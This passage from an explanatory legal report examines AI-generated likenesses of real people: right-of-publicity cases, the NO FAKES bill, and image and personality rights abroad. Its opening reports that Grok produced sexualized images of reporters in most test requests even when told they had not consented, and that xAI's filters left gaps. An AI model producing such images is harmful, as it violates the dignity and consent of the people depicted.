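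The restrictions had obvious gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. The result therefore depended on where a user made the request, even though the same company ran the account, the app and the website.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualized or humiliating versions and often told Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed something. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a difference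 at least that large roughly one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time.

These photographs showed reporters rather than celebrities, but they are relevant to the singer's case. Grok received a photograph of each person and, in many cases, an explicit statement that the person objected. It did not need a list of famous names or a guess about consent to apply the rule that xAI had just announced for its public account.

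Later evidence is mixed. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the magazine WIRED had found dozens of sexualized pictures and videos of famous women and one politician on Grok's website. Some were obviously artificial, but others were highly photorealistic. The site hid the dates, so some may have been made before the January changes, although links to others had appeared on X only days earlier. The companies removed the material after WIRED asked about it. Researchers told WIRED that Grok's new filters seemed to have reduced the number of pictures that undressed real people.

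WIRED tried similar requests on other services. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused them, but Gemini refused one and accepted another, producing a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. A few months earlier, Gemini had refused all of Reuters' requests for pictures of people in revealing clothing, but it did not refuse every degrading scene.

By November 2026, xAI had become part of SpaceX, and Oregon and Virginia were suing over the images. The company said it had promptly tightened Grok's protections and kept testing and adjusting them as abusers changed tactics, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). It also blamed users who had worked hard to get around its safeguards. AI Forensics found that the users in its sample had needed only simple, direct requests, although people can evade filters. Virginia alleges that its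 investigators were still getting inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued, according to Popular AI.

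## The right of publicity in the United States

When no filter blocks an image of a real person, that person has to rely on the law. In the United States, the law that deals most directly with faces is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. State statutes and court decisions create this right, and there is no general federal version, so the rules vary by state. California's are the most developed, partly because many of the people who sue over the use of their faces work there.

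### What the person in the picture has to prove

A California appeals court set out the usual elements in 1983, when the actor Clint Eastwood sued the *National Enquirer*:

1. The defendant used the claimant's identity.
2. The defendant gained an advantage from it, commercially or otherwise.
3. The claimant did not consent.
4. The claimant suffered an injury as a result.

A lost fee is enough of an injury, so a famous person doesn't have to show humiliation or a damaged reputation.

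A recent lawsuit by the basketball player LeBron James shows how these elements fit a generated likeness. On November 17, 2026, he sued PlayVision, which makes a sports-betting research app called Bron, and its two founders in federal court in New York. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) describes the advertisement, in which an AI-generated figure resembling James sat in a locker room and scrolled through the app. The figure had his tattoos and wore a number 23 jersey with his nickname, "Bron", on it. According to the complaint, as summarized in EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026), the advertisement also simulated his voice and drew about a million views on X in its first day.

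The alleged advantage to PlayVision was more downloads and paid subscriptions. To show injury, James's lawyers say that he normally earns tens of millions of dollars from an endorsement and already has an exclusive deal with Polymarket, a prediction market. They also say that the advertisement showed him looking through bets on NBA players, although the league forbids its players to bet on its games. PlayVision removed the clip from its own accounts after a letter from the lawyers, but other people's reposts stayed up. James is seeking a court order, the company's profits and damages, including the market value of his name, according to an Associated Press story in The Akron Legal News. He is also suing for trademark infringement. The court has not yet ruled.

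The basketball star in the imagined advertisement would have much the same case.

### Two claims in California

A claimant in California can sue under judge-made common law, section 3344 of the Civil Code, or both.

| | Common law | Section 3344 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Identity, in any recognizable form | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness |
| Kind of use | Any use to the defendant's advantage | Use on or in products, or to advertise or sell something |
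| State of mind | A mistake is no defense | The defendant must have used the identity knowingly |
| Money | Compensation for the harm | At least $750, plus profits; the loser pays the winner's legal fees |

*White v. Samsung* (1992) shows that California's common-law right of publicity can cover uses that its statute, section 3344, does not. Samsung advertised its video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry, standing by a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. A federal appeals court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but it allowed her common-law claim because viewers could easily tell whom Samsung meant.

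The statute's "likeness" is thus narrower than the term as used here. Under the common law, an advertiser could lose even if the generator got the star's face wrong, as long as the jersey, the tattoos and the setting identified him. Judge Alex Kozinski objected to the White decision because he thought it gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them.

### How the First Amendment limits the right

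Courts have to reconcile the right of publicity with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because a right to control every use of one's identity would let politicians suppress criticism. The Supreme Court took up this conflict in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio fair, and a television station broadcast his whole act, which lasted about 15 seconds. The Court ruled for Zacchini five to four, reasoning that the station could report on the act but that showing all of it took away what he was selling.

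A still picture rarely takes anyone's entire performance, so later California cases are more useful here. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the artist Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The California Supreme Court borrowed an idea from copyright law and asked whether he had transformed the likeness. Under this test, the First Amendment protects a work that uses a celebrity's likeness as one of the raw materials of something original, but not a work in which the likeness is "the very sum and substance". Saderup lost because his drawing was a skilled but conventional portrait.

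The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter lost under the same test two years later. DC Comics had published a comic with two villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had the brothers' long white hair but were half human and half giant worm. In *Winter v. DC Comics*, the court held that these were fanciful characters rather than portraits, and that it didn't matter whether the comic was a parody.

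Electronic Arts sold a college football video game whose players had no names but matched real athletes in jersey number, height, weight and home state. Two former quarterbacks, Ryan Hart and Sam Keller, sued separately, and in 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled against the company, each by two votes to one. The game contained plenty of original artwork, but the majorities focused on the athletes, who were shown doing what they were known for. The dissenting judges wanted to assess the game as a whole. The company also argued that users could change a player's appearance, but the court in Hart's case did not think this excused starting with a realistic likeness.

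Not every state uses this test. Missouri courts ask whether the main purpose of a work is to exploit someone's fame or to express something. Missouri's Supreme Court ruled for Tony Twist, a hockey player whose name a comic book had given to a gangster, though California courts might well have protected the comic.

### The test on three pictures

The California test comes down to a series of questions:

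1. Is the picture an expressive work or an advertisement for something else? The test is for expressive works.
2. Is the likeness raw material for the picture, or is it the whole point?
3. Do the creative elements outweigh the literal ones?
4. If the answer is still unclear, does the picture's market value come mainly from the celebrity's fame? If it doesn't, the First Amendment generally protects the picture. If it does, the picture may still qualify because of what the artist added.

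The advertisement fails simply because its purpose is to sell a product. It would probably fail on the other questions too, because it realistically shows a basketball star holding a shoe, which is what people expect of basketball stars, much like the quarterbacks in the game, and the company chose him because he is famous.

The cartoon of the prime minister as a giant baby easily passes the test because it is not a literal likeness. The joke comes from the baby's body, the absurd scale and the drawing style. The prime minister's face is necessary, but only as raw material, like the Winters' hair in the drawings of the worm-men. A cartoonist who sold the picture on T-shirts would be making money partly from the prime minister's fame, but should still win a right of publicity case.

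The arrest picture is harder to assess under this test. The prime minister's likeness is completely literal, which counts against the user. But the handcuffs, the officers and the whole event are invented. The test measures how much someone added, and false details count as additions, so a judge who only counted creative elements might find more of them in this hoax than in Saderup's drawing.

The prime minister's case may fail before it reaches this test. A claim under section 3344 would be weak because the user has not put the picture on a product or used it to sell anything. The common-law claim is more plausible because it covers non-commercial advantages, which could include attention. Section 3344 exempts news, but calling the picture news might not protect the user. In the Eastwood case, the *Enquirer* had allegedly invented a love triangle, and the court held that a publisher who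 knowingly presents fiction as fact cannot rely on the protection for news. Even so, the prime minister's main complaint is that the picture is false, which defamation law addresses more directly.

### Why a realistic portrait is hard to place

Suppose someone generates a plain, realistic portrait of the basketball star, with no product in it, and sells it as a poster. Making every pixel new does little to weaken the star's publicity claim, because every line in Saderup's charcoal drawing was new too. The court compared his drawing with the Stooges' likenesses, not with any particular photograph of them.

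Realism does not always count against a picture, though. In 2018, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama that portrayed her realistically, without her permission, as part of a much larger story. In the earlier Saderup case, the California Supreme Court had suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might also be protected, even though he worked from photographs, because he used the images to comment on fame.

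The poster has no story or commentary, and its value lies wholly in the likeness, so it should fail the California court's test, which asks whether a work has become primarily "the defendant's own expression". The test is harder to apply if the seller types a few more words and puts the star in a suit of armor, in a thunderstorm, in the style of an old oil painting. In 2001, judges could assume that creative additions took some effort and reflected what an artist wanted to express. With a generator, they take the seller very little effort, and the seller may not have had any of them in mind.

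The question about market value seems the most useful of the four in cases like this. If buyers would pay just as much for an image of the star without the armor, then adding the armor probably shouldn't protect the seller from liability.

### Does an operator use anyone's identity?

James sued the company that advertised with his likeness. No maker of a general-purpose image or video model is among the defendants, so the case will probably not settle whether an operator that sells general-purpose image generation "uses" the people its model can depict.

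One can reasonably argue that it does, since users pay for a service partly because it can draw people they know. Developers sometimes add this ability deliberately, as Alibaba's collection of named subjects shows. The common law covers using someone's identity for any advantage, and section 3344 covers use "in" a product. Electronic Arts could not avoid liability by pointing out that no single quarterback accounted for the game's sales, and an operator with millions of famous faces in its model is in some ways doing the same thing on a larger scale.

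The opposing argument is that the user, not the operator, chooses whom to depict. Electronic Arts put Hart into the game before anyone bought it, whereas an image generator depicts no one until a user types a name or uploads a photograph. On this view, the operator doesn't use a person's identity, just as a pencil company doesn't use the prime minister's identity when a customer draws a cartoon. Section 3344 also requires both a knowing use and a direct connection with the sale. Few people subscribe for the sake of any one celebrity, so the link between that person's fame and the operator's revenue is weak.

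The pencil comparison is too generous, because an image model has learned people's faces. But the ability to draw someone should not by itself count as a use of their likeness, since an operator would then owe something to everyone its model could draw, even people no user had ever asked for. A right of publicity claim is much stronger when the operator selects people itself, by showing their likenesses in its marketing or offering them in a menu.

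Several early rulings fit that distinction, though none concerns a celebrity's face in a text-to-image model:

- In *Young v. NeoCortext* (2023), a contestant from the reality show *Big Brother* sued the maker of Reface, an app that puts users' faces onto other people's bodies. He said that the free pictures, including some of him, served to sell paid subscriptions. A federal judge in California let the claim continue and declined to find, at that early stage, that the face swaps were transformative.
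- In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), three artists complained that people could use their names to get pictures in their styles. Another federal judge in California dismissed their publicity claims, with permission to try again, because they had not shown that the companies used those names to advertise or sell anything.
- In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors sued a company that they said had sold AI copies of their voices under invented names. A federal judge in New York allowed their claims under that state's publicity statute to proceed.

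### Newer state laws

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Besides unauthorized advertising, it covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person did not authorize it. The statute defines "likeness" as the use of someone's image for commercial purposes, so it may not reach a picture that nobody profits from. The act also covers anyone who distributes software or another tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization.

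An add-on trained on one singer fits that clause well, but ChatGPT's image generator does not, because most images people make with it don't depict real individuals. The act exempts news, satire, parody and similar uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

California's recent laws on digital replicas mostly concern performers. A 2024 law makes certain contracts unenforceable if they let a studio replace an actor's work with a replica. It applies when the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Another law sets damages of at least $10,000 for unauthorized replicas of dead celebrities in films, videos and sound recordings, but it doesn't cover still pictures. The living basketball star would still rely on section 3344 and the common law.

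New York has required written consent since 1903 for the use of a living person's name or picture in advertising or trade. It later added rules on replicas of dead performers. A newer law, in effect since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but the term covers only generated people who are not recognizable as a real performer. An advertiser would have to disclose an invented basketball player under this law, while an image of a recognizable star would fall under the 1903 consent rule.

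### The NO FAKES bill

Congress is considering a federal right of this kind. The NO FAKES bill would let every individual, famous or not, control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn set out its details in a replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. This would probably affect the five test cases as follows:

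| Test case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Arrest picture | Covered. A hoax is not genuine news or satire. |
| Cartoon | Outside the bill, because it isn't highly realistic. |
| Advertisement | Covered. |
| Wrong face | Outside the bill, because nobody could identify the councillor from it. |
| Sexualized picture | Covered if highly realistic. |

The biggest change from existing publicity law would be in the case of the arrest picture, where the prime minister would not have to show any commercial use. The user would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Labeling the picture "AI-generated" would not be a defense.

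The bill excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses, but not if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Federal law defines that phrase narrowly, so a suggestive pose might not qualify. The singer could still sue then, but the publisher could argue that the picture was satire.

Another provision makes an exception for coincidental resemblance, but only to people who lack public recognition or whose likeness has no commercial value. The website would therefore not be liable to a stranger whose face happened to match the councillor's invented one, but the exception would not protect it if the face happened to match a film star's.

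In a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, Donaldson (2026) describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" a replica, but the substitute's list of prohibited acts covers only making a replica available to the public. Someone who generated the arrest picture and kept it private would not violate the substitute.

The bill's rules for tools resemble Tennessee's law but are more detailed. A product or service is unlawful if its makers primarily designed it to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified individuals, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if someone knowingly markets it for that purpose. Providers of other tools are not liable for what users make merely because they supplied the tool. This would normally protect OpenAI, but not the maker of an add-on designed to depict one particular person. An operator that posts the pictures itself, as Grok's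 account did on X, might also have trouble claiming this protection, because displaying a replica is a separate act from supplying a tool.

Under the bill, an individual who broke the rules would owe at least $5,000 per work and most companies at least $25,000, although a celebrity could claim actual losses and the defendant's profits if those were higher. A platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures would owe $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work, a limit it would reach after 150 copies or displays. The bill would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230, the main federal shield for online platforms, would not protect them from claims under it.

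Platforms could avoid liability by removing a replica after a valid notice and, in many cases, blocking later uploads of the same file. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would create another layer of internet censorship. The bill's terms partly support her argument. To have a removed picture restored, a person must sign a statement before a notary, accept a federal court's jurisdiction and wait at least 14 days, by which time a political joke may have lost its point. The bill penalizes dishonest notices, at $25,000 or more each, but a cautious platform still has more reason to remove a realistic satirical picture than to keep it up.

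The bill would preserve state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, including the ELVIS Act and section 3344. It would replace many later state rules on replicas in expressive works, with exceptions for rules on sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. A few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), lists Coons and 15 other senators from both parties as sponsors. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*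 (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

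## Rights over one's image outside the United States

The American right of publicity mostly protects the commercial value of a person's identity. English law does too, but more narrowly. Many other countries, especially those with civil-law systems, recognize personality rights, which protect a person's image and dignity whether or not money is involved. In an early example from 1858, a Paris court stopped the sale of a drawing of the actress Rachel on her deathbed after her family objected to the intrusion.

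The difference matters most for pictures that aren't used to sell anything. The prime minister in the arrest picture has lost no endorsement income, so a law protecting commercial value offers little help, but a law protecting dignity may apply as soon as someone publishes the picture. A cartoon can also offend its subject's dignity, so laws protecting dignity need to allow satire.

Few countries protect only the personal or only the commercial interests in a person's image. In a 1999 case about Marlene Dietrich, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the personality right also covers commercial interests, and that her heir could enforce them.

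### England

English law does not give people a general right to control pictures of themselves. Celebrities rely mainly on passing off, a claim that developed to protect traders from competitors who imitate their goods. The claimant has to show goodwill (a reputation that attracts customers), a misrepresentation likely to deceive the public, and resulting damage.

In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station had sent potential advertisers a brochure with an altered photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, in which the mobile phone he was holding had been replaced with a radio labeled "Talk Radio". The judge held that a false endorsement can be passing off if the claimant has significant goodwill and a "not insignificant" part of the market would believe the endorsement. The Court of Appeal later set the damages at £25,000, the least Irvine would have charged for a real endorsement.

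The basketball star could make the same argument about the generated advertisement. The claim depends on what customers believe, so it doesn't matter whether the company edited a photograph or generated the whole scene.

In *Fenty v Arcadia* (2015), the singer Rihanna sued over a Topshop T-shirt with her picture on it. Topshop had a license from the photographer but not from her. She won only because fans might think she had approved the shirt, since Topshop had previously publicized its connections with her and the picture resembled publicity for one of her albums. One of the three appeal judges called the case close to the borderline.

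A plain generated poster of the basketball star might therefore be lawful in England if buyers didn't think the star had authorized it, even though it would probably fail California's test. Passing off would not help the prime minister against the arrest picture or the cartoon, because neither suggests an endorsement.

### Germany

Germany has had a statute on images, usually called the KUG, since 1907. It followed a scandal in which two photographers broke into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead and photographed the body. Section 22 forbids distributing or publicly displaying a person's image without their consent. Courts apply it to drawings and even to lookalikes if people recognize the subject, so "image" in the statute means roughly what "likeness" means in this report.

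Section 23 makes exceptions, most importantly for images from the sphere of contemporary history, which can include current politics and sport. Another covers some images that serve a higher interest of art. Neither applies if publication would violate a legitimate interest of the person depicted, so courts usually weigh the public's interest against the individual's. Courts have also derived a general personality right from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free personal development. This right covers harms that the 1907 statute does not.

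This weighing can protect even an advertisement. After Oskar Lafontaine suddenly resigned as finance minister in 1999, the car rental company Sixt ran an advertisement showing portraits of the cabinet with his crossed out. The text offered to lease cars to employees on probation. The Federal Court of Justice ruled for Sixt in 2006 because the advertisement was a satirical comment on a political event and did not suggest that Lafontaine recommended the company. The imagined advertisement with the basketball star contains no such comment, so the star should win.

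The most useful German case for generated pictures concerns a slight distortion of a man's face. A business magazine had put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and sat him on a crumbling letter T, the company's logo. Sommer did not object to the satire, but he complained that the magazine had also stretched his head by about 5%, changing his face in a way readers could not notice. In 2005, the Federal Constitutional Court set aside a ruling against him. It reasoned that a photograph implies that the person really looks like that, and that a satirical setting does not justify a hidden distortion.

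By that reasoning, a hidden alteration in a photorealistic joke can be unlawful even when the joke's obvious distortions are lawful. If a generator puts the prime minister's head on a giant baby but also makes the face look ill, viewers will know the body is invented but may believe the face is accurate. A hand-drawn style avoids the problem because people don't take a drawing as a record of someone's exact features. The arrest picture is much worse than the Sommer montage because the entire event is made up and the picture gives no sign of it.

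In August 2025, a Berlin court applied these principles to AI when it ordered the maker of two YouTube videos to pay €4,000 for using an artificial voice that resembled that of Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis.

### France

French courts derive a right to one's image from article 9 of the Civil Code, which protects private life. In 2008, the airline Ryanair ran an advertisement with a photograph of President Nicolas Sarkozy and Carla Bruni, adding a speech bubble in which Bruni said her whole family could fly in for her wedding. A Paris court awarded €60,000 to Bruni, a singer and former model who charged for the use of her image. It awarded Sarkozy the one euro he had asked for, protecting his image without treating it as something he sold.

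Later that year, Sarkozy tried to ban a voodoo doll printed with his face and sold with pins. The Paris Court of Appeal allowed sales to continue but required a notice on the box stating that sticking pins in the doll offended his dignity. French law therefore permits a good deal of satire, even in products for sale, but a politician can still get a symbolic remedy.

France has also made it a crime, under article 226-8 of the Criminal Code since 2024, to share algorithmically generated content showing a person's image without their consent, unless its artificial origin is obvious or expressly stated. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the content is shared online. France has a separate offense for sexual deepfakes, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

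The user who posts the arrest picture as news seems clearly guilty under article 226-8. A label would have avoided the offense. The cartoon is a harder case, because the test under the article is whether it is obvious that an algorithm generated the content, not whether the scene is obviously untrue. Readers can see that the prime minister is not a giant baby, but they may well think that a human cartoonist drew the picture. Given the importance of free expression, a court would probably not punish a harmless cartoon on this ground, but the literal wording leaves some risk if the cartoon is unlabeled.

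### China

Article 1018 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, defines a likeness as an external image, in any medium, by which people can identify a particular person. This covers generated pictures and caricatures. Article 1019 forbids infringing a person's right to their likeness by defacing or vilifying it or by falsifying it with information technology. It also requires consent both to make a likeness and to publish it, with exceptions that include news reporting, study and the public interest.

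Read literally, article 1019 could apply to the sexualized picture even if the user never shared it. The cartoon is at greater risk than in Germany or France, because the code forbids vilification and its list of exceptions doesn't mention satire. A cartoonist would have to argue that the public interest justified the picture.

The Beijing Internet Court has applied these rules to software. In one case, users of an app created virtual companions using the name and pictures of a well-known television host. The company behind the app argued that users had supplied the material, but the court held it liable because it had designed the app to encourage and organize such use. The court awarded the host about 200,000 yuan.

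In 2024, the same court decided two cases about a face-swapping app. The company had used videos of women in traditional costume as templates, letting users put their own faces on the women's bodies. The court rejected the women's image claims because the clothes, makeup and poses that remained did not identify them. But it found that the company had violated their rights over personal information by processing videos of their faces to make the templates.

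### India

India has no statute on personality rights. Its High Courts have built protection from copyright, passing off and the constitutional right to privacy, and they often grant it through temporary orders at the start of a case.

The best-known order concerning AI came in September 2023, in a suit the actor Anil Kapoor brought in the Delhi High Court against 16 named defendants and others unknown. The court temporarily prohibited commercial use of his name, image, voice and other attributes, including the catchphrase "jhakaas", whether through AI, face morphing, deepfakes or other means. In 2024, the Bombay High Court gave the singer Arijit Singh similar protection against tools that imitated his voice. Many other celebrities have since obtained similar orders.

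Such orders would easily cover the advertisement. They are less reliable guides to the law, because courts often grant them before any defendant has argued a case, and the wording can cover much more than the examples the judge has seen. In the Kapoor order, the judge acknowledged that criticism, satire and parody can be legitimate. In *Digital Collectibles v Galactus* (2023), a contested case about digital player cards, another Delhi judge refused an order and held that free speech protects satire, art and news even when someone makes money from them. The cartoon should therefore be lawful, but a platform that has just received a sweeping order may remove it anyway.

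### Japan

Japan has a comparatively exact test for commercial use. In 2007, a women's magazine ran an article about losing weight with the dance routines of Pink Lady, a singing duo from the 1970s, and illustrated it with 14 old photographs of them. The singers sued. In 2012, the Supreme Court recognized a right of publicity, which it derived from the personality right, but held that someone infringes it only by using a likeness *solely* to exploit its power to attract customers. It gave three examples:

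- selling the likeness itself as something to look at, such as a poster;
- putting it on goods to make them stand out;
- using it to advertise goods.

Pink Lady lost because the pictures illustrated the article and were small, black-and-white, and filled only part of three pages in a magazine of about 200. The generated advertisement matches the third example, and a plain poster of the basketball star matches the first. Japan would therefore probably prohibit the poster, while England might allow it.

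Japanese law separately protects people from pictures of them that go beyond what society should tolerate, whether or not anyone profits. In 2005, the Supreme Court considered courtroom drawings of a woman accused of poisoning people with curry. It allowed drawings of her listening and gesturing, but not one of her in handcuffs with a rope around her waist, which it considered insulting. The prime minister should have an even stronger complaint about the arrest picture, because it shows an arrest that never happened, whereas the woman really had been under arrest. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk, Japanese authorities have begun to examine how civil liability applies to AI-generated likenesses and voices.

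### Denmark's bill on realistic imitations

Denmark is trying to pass a law specifically on realistic imitations. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on October 8, 2026, and hopes it will take effect at the new year. The bill follows a June 2025 agreement between the three parties then in government and six others. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), which Denmark submitted to the European Commission, explains the intended rules in detail, though the bill may differ on some points.

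Danish law already covers the advertisement, because nobody may use a person's image commercially without consent. The draft cites a 1965 Supreme Court ruling about the actor Buster Larsen for this principle. A 2010 ruling about Andrea Elisabeth Rudolph supports compensating both famous and private people for other unlawful publication of their images.

The draft's section 73a would go further and prohibit anyone from publicly sharing a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics without consent. It would protect everyone, including foreigners, until 50 years after the year of their death. The publisher would have to prove consent, and the person imitated could withdraw it for future publication. Sharing a fake by mistake would still break the rule, but it would not be a crime. People could seek compensation in the civil courts. The main aim is to make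 it easier to get platforms to remove such pictures as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Under the draft act, an imitation is "realistic" only if viewers are likely to confuse it with a real depiction of the person. The rule does not cover a lifelike digital portrait in the style of a drawing or painting, or a picture of someone with neon green skin and pink eyes. Discreet fangs or elven ears, however, might not be enough to prevent confusion. A clear label also generally takes a picture outside the rule, although another passage treats a label only as reducing the likelihood of confusion. Under the American NO FAKES bill, by contrast, a label would not be a defense.

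The cartoon is therefore safe whether or not it is satire. Section 73a makes an exception for realistic pictures that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, but it doesn't protect misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. The draft act gives the example of a caricature in which a realistic imitation of the chief of police encourages vigilante justice. Damage to reputation has to be particularly significant, such as a risk that the person will lose a job or that the public will associate them with crimes. Politicians have to tolerate more criticism than other people, but a publisher is still safer the more obvious the joke is.

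The arrest picture would fall under the ban because it looks real and its publisher presents it as news. A comedian who posted the same picture as a joke would have to argue that viewers understood the joke. If they didn't, the comedian's intentions would not help, because the draft's ban depends on the danger, not on what the publisher knew.

Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps both the exception for satire and its limit. The think tank Justitia had objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and the Danish parliament's culture committee, Kulturudvalget, raised this concern with the minister in a written question. The objection is a good one, since satire usually consists of untrue statements. The draft does define the term, but the definition includes any untrue or misleading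 information that could harm someone's reputation, so the limit depends mostly on how the words "seriously" and "clearly" are interpreted.

Stampe told B.T. that drawing the line would be hard and that the courts would have to do it. She also described seeing a photograph from her profile turned into a video in which she appeared to speak, which she found deeply intrusive even if it carried a satire label. Her reaction reflects the dignity approach, but the draft aimed mostly to prevent confusion, so it might not have covered a clearly labeled video.

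Scholars and officials also disagree about whether these rules belong in copyright law. Kulturudvalget (2025) asked the minister to respond to the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who supported the aim but considered copyright the wrong framework. Copyright traditionally encourages people to share and license creative work, while this rule is meant to stop them from sharing something. In the draft, the ministry replies that copyright law already governs much of the material people use to make imitations, and that the new right belongs beside a related one for performers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that Denmark promoted its approach during its presidency of the EU Council in late 2025.

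### Is a generated face personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, and the United Kingdom has kept a very similar law. A recognizable generated picture of the prime minister therefore counts as personal data, even though it is not a photograph. A false statement can also be personal data, because information does not have to be true to relate to someone.

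The GDPR doesn't make every generated picture of a public figure unlawful. It excludes purely personal activities, so it generally doesn't apply to someone who makes a cartoon of a film star at home and shows it to a friend. Countries must also reconcile data protection with free expression, including journalism and art. A company that uses the star's face to sell shoes has a much weaker defense.

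Whether the *model* contains personal data is a harder question. Nobody can open a model's file and find a portrait. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, rejected the idea that this alone makes a model anonymous. It said authorities should decide case by case. For a model trained on personal data to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use:

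1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or not, by giving the model prompts.

The board also said that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set can't be anonymous, and gave the example of a model tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. An add-on trained to produce one singer's face is the visual equivalent.

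The answer is less clear for general image generators. The board asks about information relating to a person, which includes Obama's facial features in Stable Diffusion's picture of him, even though the picture was not a copy by the pixel-based definition in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. A model that reliably draws a politician from a name alone should therefore have trouble passing the second part of the test. A developer could reply that the new picture is only a statistical guess, but a recognizable guess still shows viewers what the real person looks like. If this view is right, the GDPR could apply to storing and distributing the model as well as to the pictures it makes.

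An operator's name filter could make a hosted service less likely to generate someone's face, but it would not affect an open-weight model that people run themselves.

### Correcting an invented face

The councillor's case is almost the reverse, because if the training data contained nothing about the councillor, the model holds no personal data about them to extract. The invented face becomes information about the councillor when someone attaches their name to it. A website that publishes it as a portrait is therefore probably processing inaccurate personal data. An operator that returns the face in response to the councillor's name may be doing so too, although it could argue that the result was only an illustration, especially if it had told users so.

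The GDPR requires organizations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, taking into account what they use the data for. A website that shows an inaccurate generated picture of someone can easily comply by deleting it or replacing it with a photograph. The image generator's operator can also delete any stored copy, but the next request may produce another wrong face, because the model generates a new one each time and has no record to correct.

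Training the model on the councillor's real face would fix the error, but it would require more personal data and let users make the arrest picture and the sexualized picture of someone who had been hard to depict. Refusing prompts that contain the name would prevent the error but also affect everyone else with that name. OpenAI faced a similar problem with text in 2024, when the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, the company said it could block information about him but could not correct the date alone.

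The most sensible remedy is probably for the service to tell users that it can't depict the councillor accurately, and either decline the request or label the face as invented. This would address the inaccuracy without collecting photographs.

### Three pictures compared

In the table, the advertisement is realistic and made without the star's consent, the cartoon is published as political comment, and the invented face is published as the councillor's real portrait. The table does not cover defamation.

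| Law | Advertisement | Cartoon | Wrong face |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (passing off) | Unlawful if customers would believe the endorsement | Lawful | No claim |
| Germany | Unlawful | Lawful | Possible claim under the general personality right |
| France | Unlawful | Lawful, but safer with an AI label | Unclear, since the face isn't the councillor's |
| China | Unlawful | Uncertain | Weak image claim; a personal-information claim is possible |
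| India | Courts would probably block it | Should be lawful, but broad orders create risk | Weak claim, since the councillor's identity has little commercial value |
| Japan | Unlawful | Lawful unless it goes beyond what society should tolerate | No publicity claim |
| Denmark | Already unlawful; the bill adds another claim | Outside the bill | Outside the bill |
| GDPR | Probably unlawful without consent | Usually protected as free expression | Probably inaccurate personal data |

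## When a generated picture is defamatory

Defamation is the publication of a false statement about someone that damages their reputation. It is the obvious claim for the prime minister to bring over the arrest picture.

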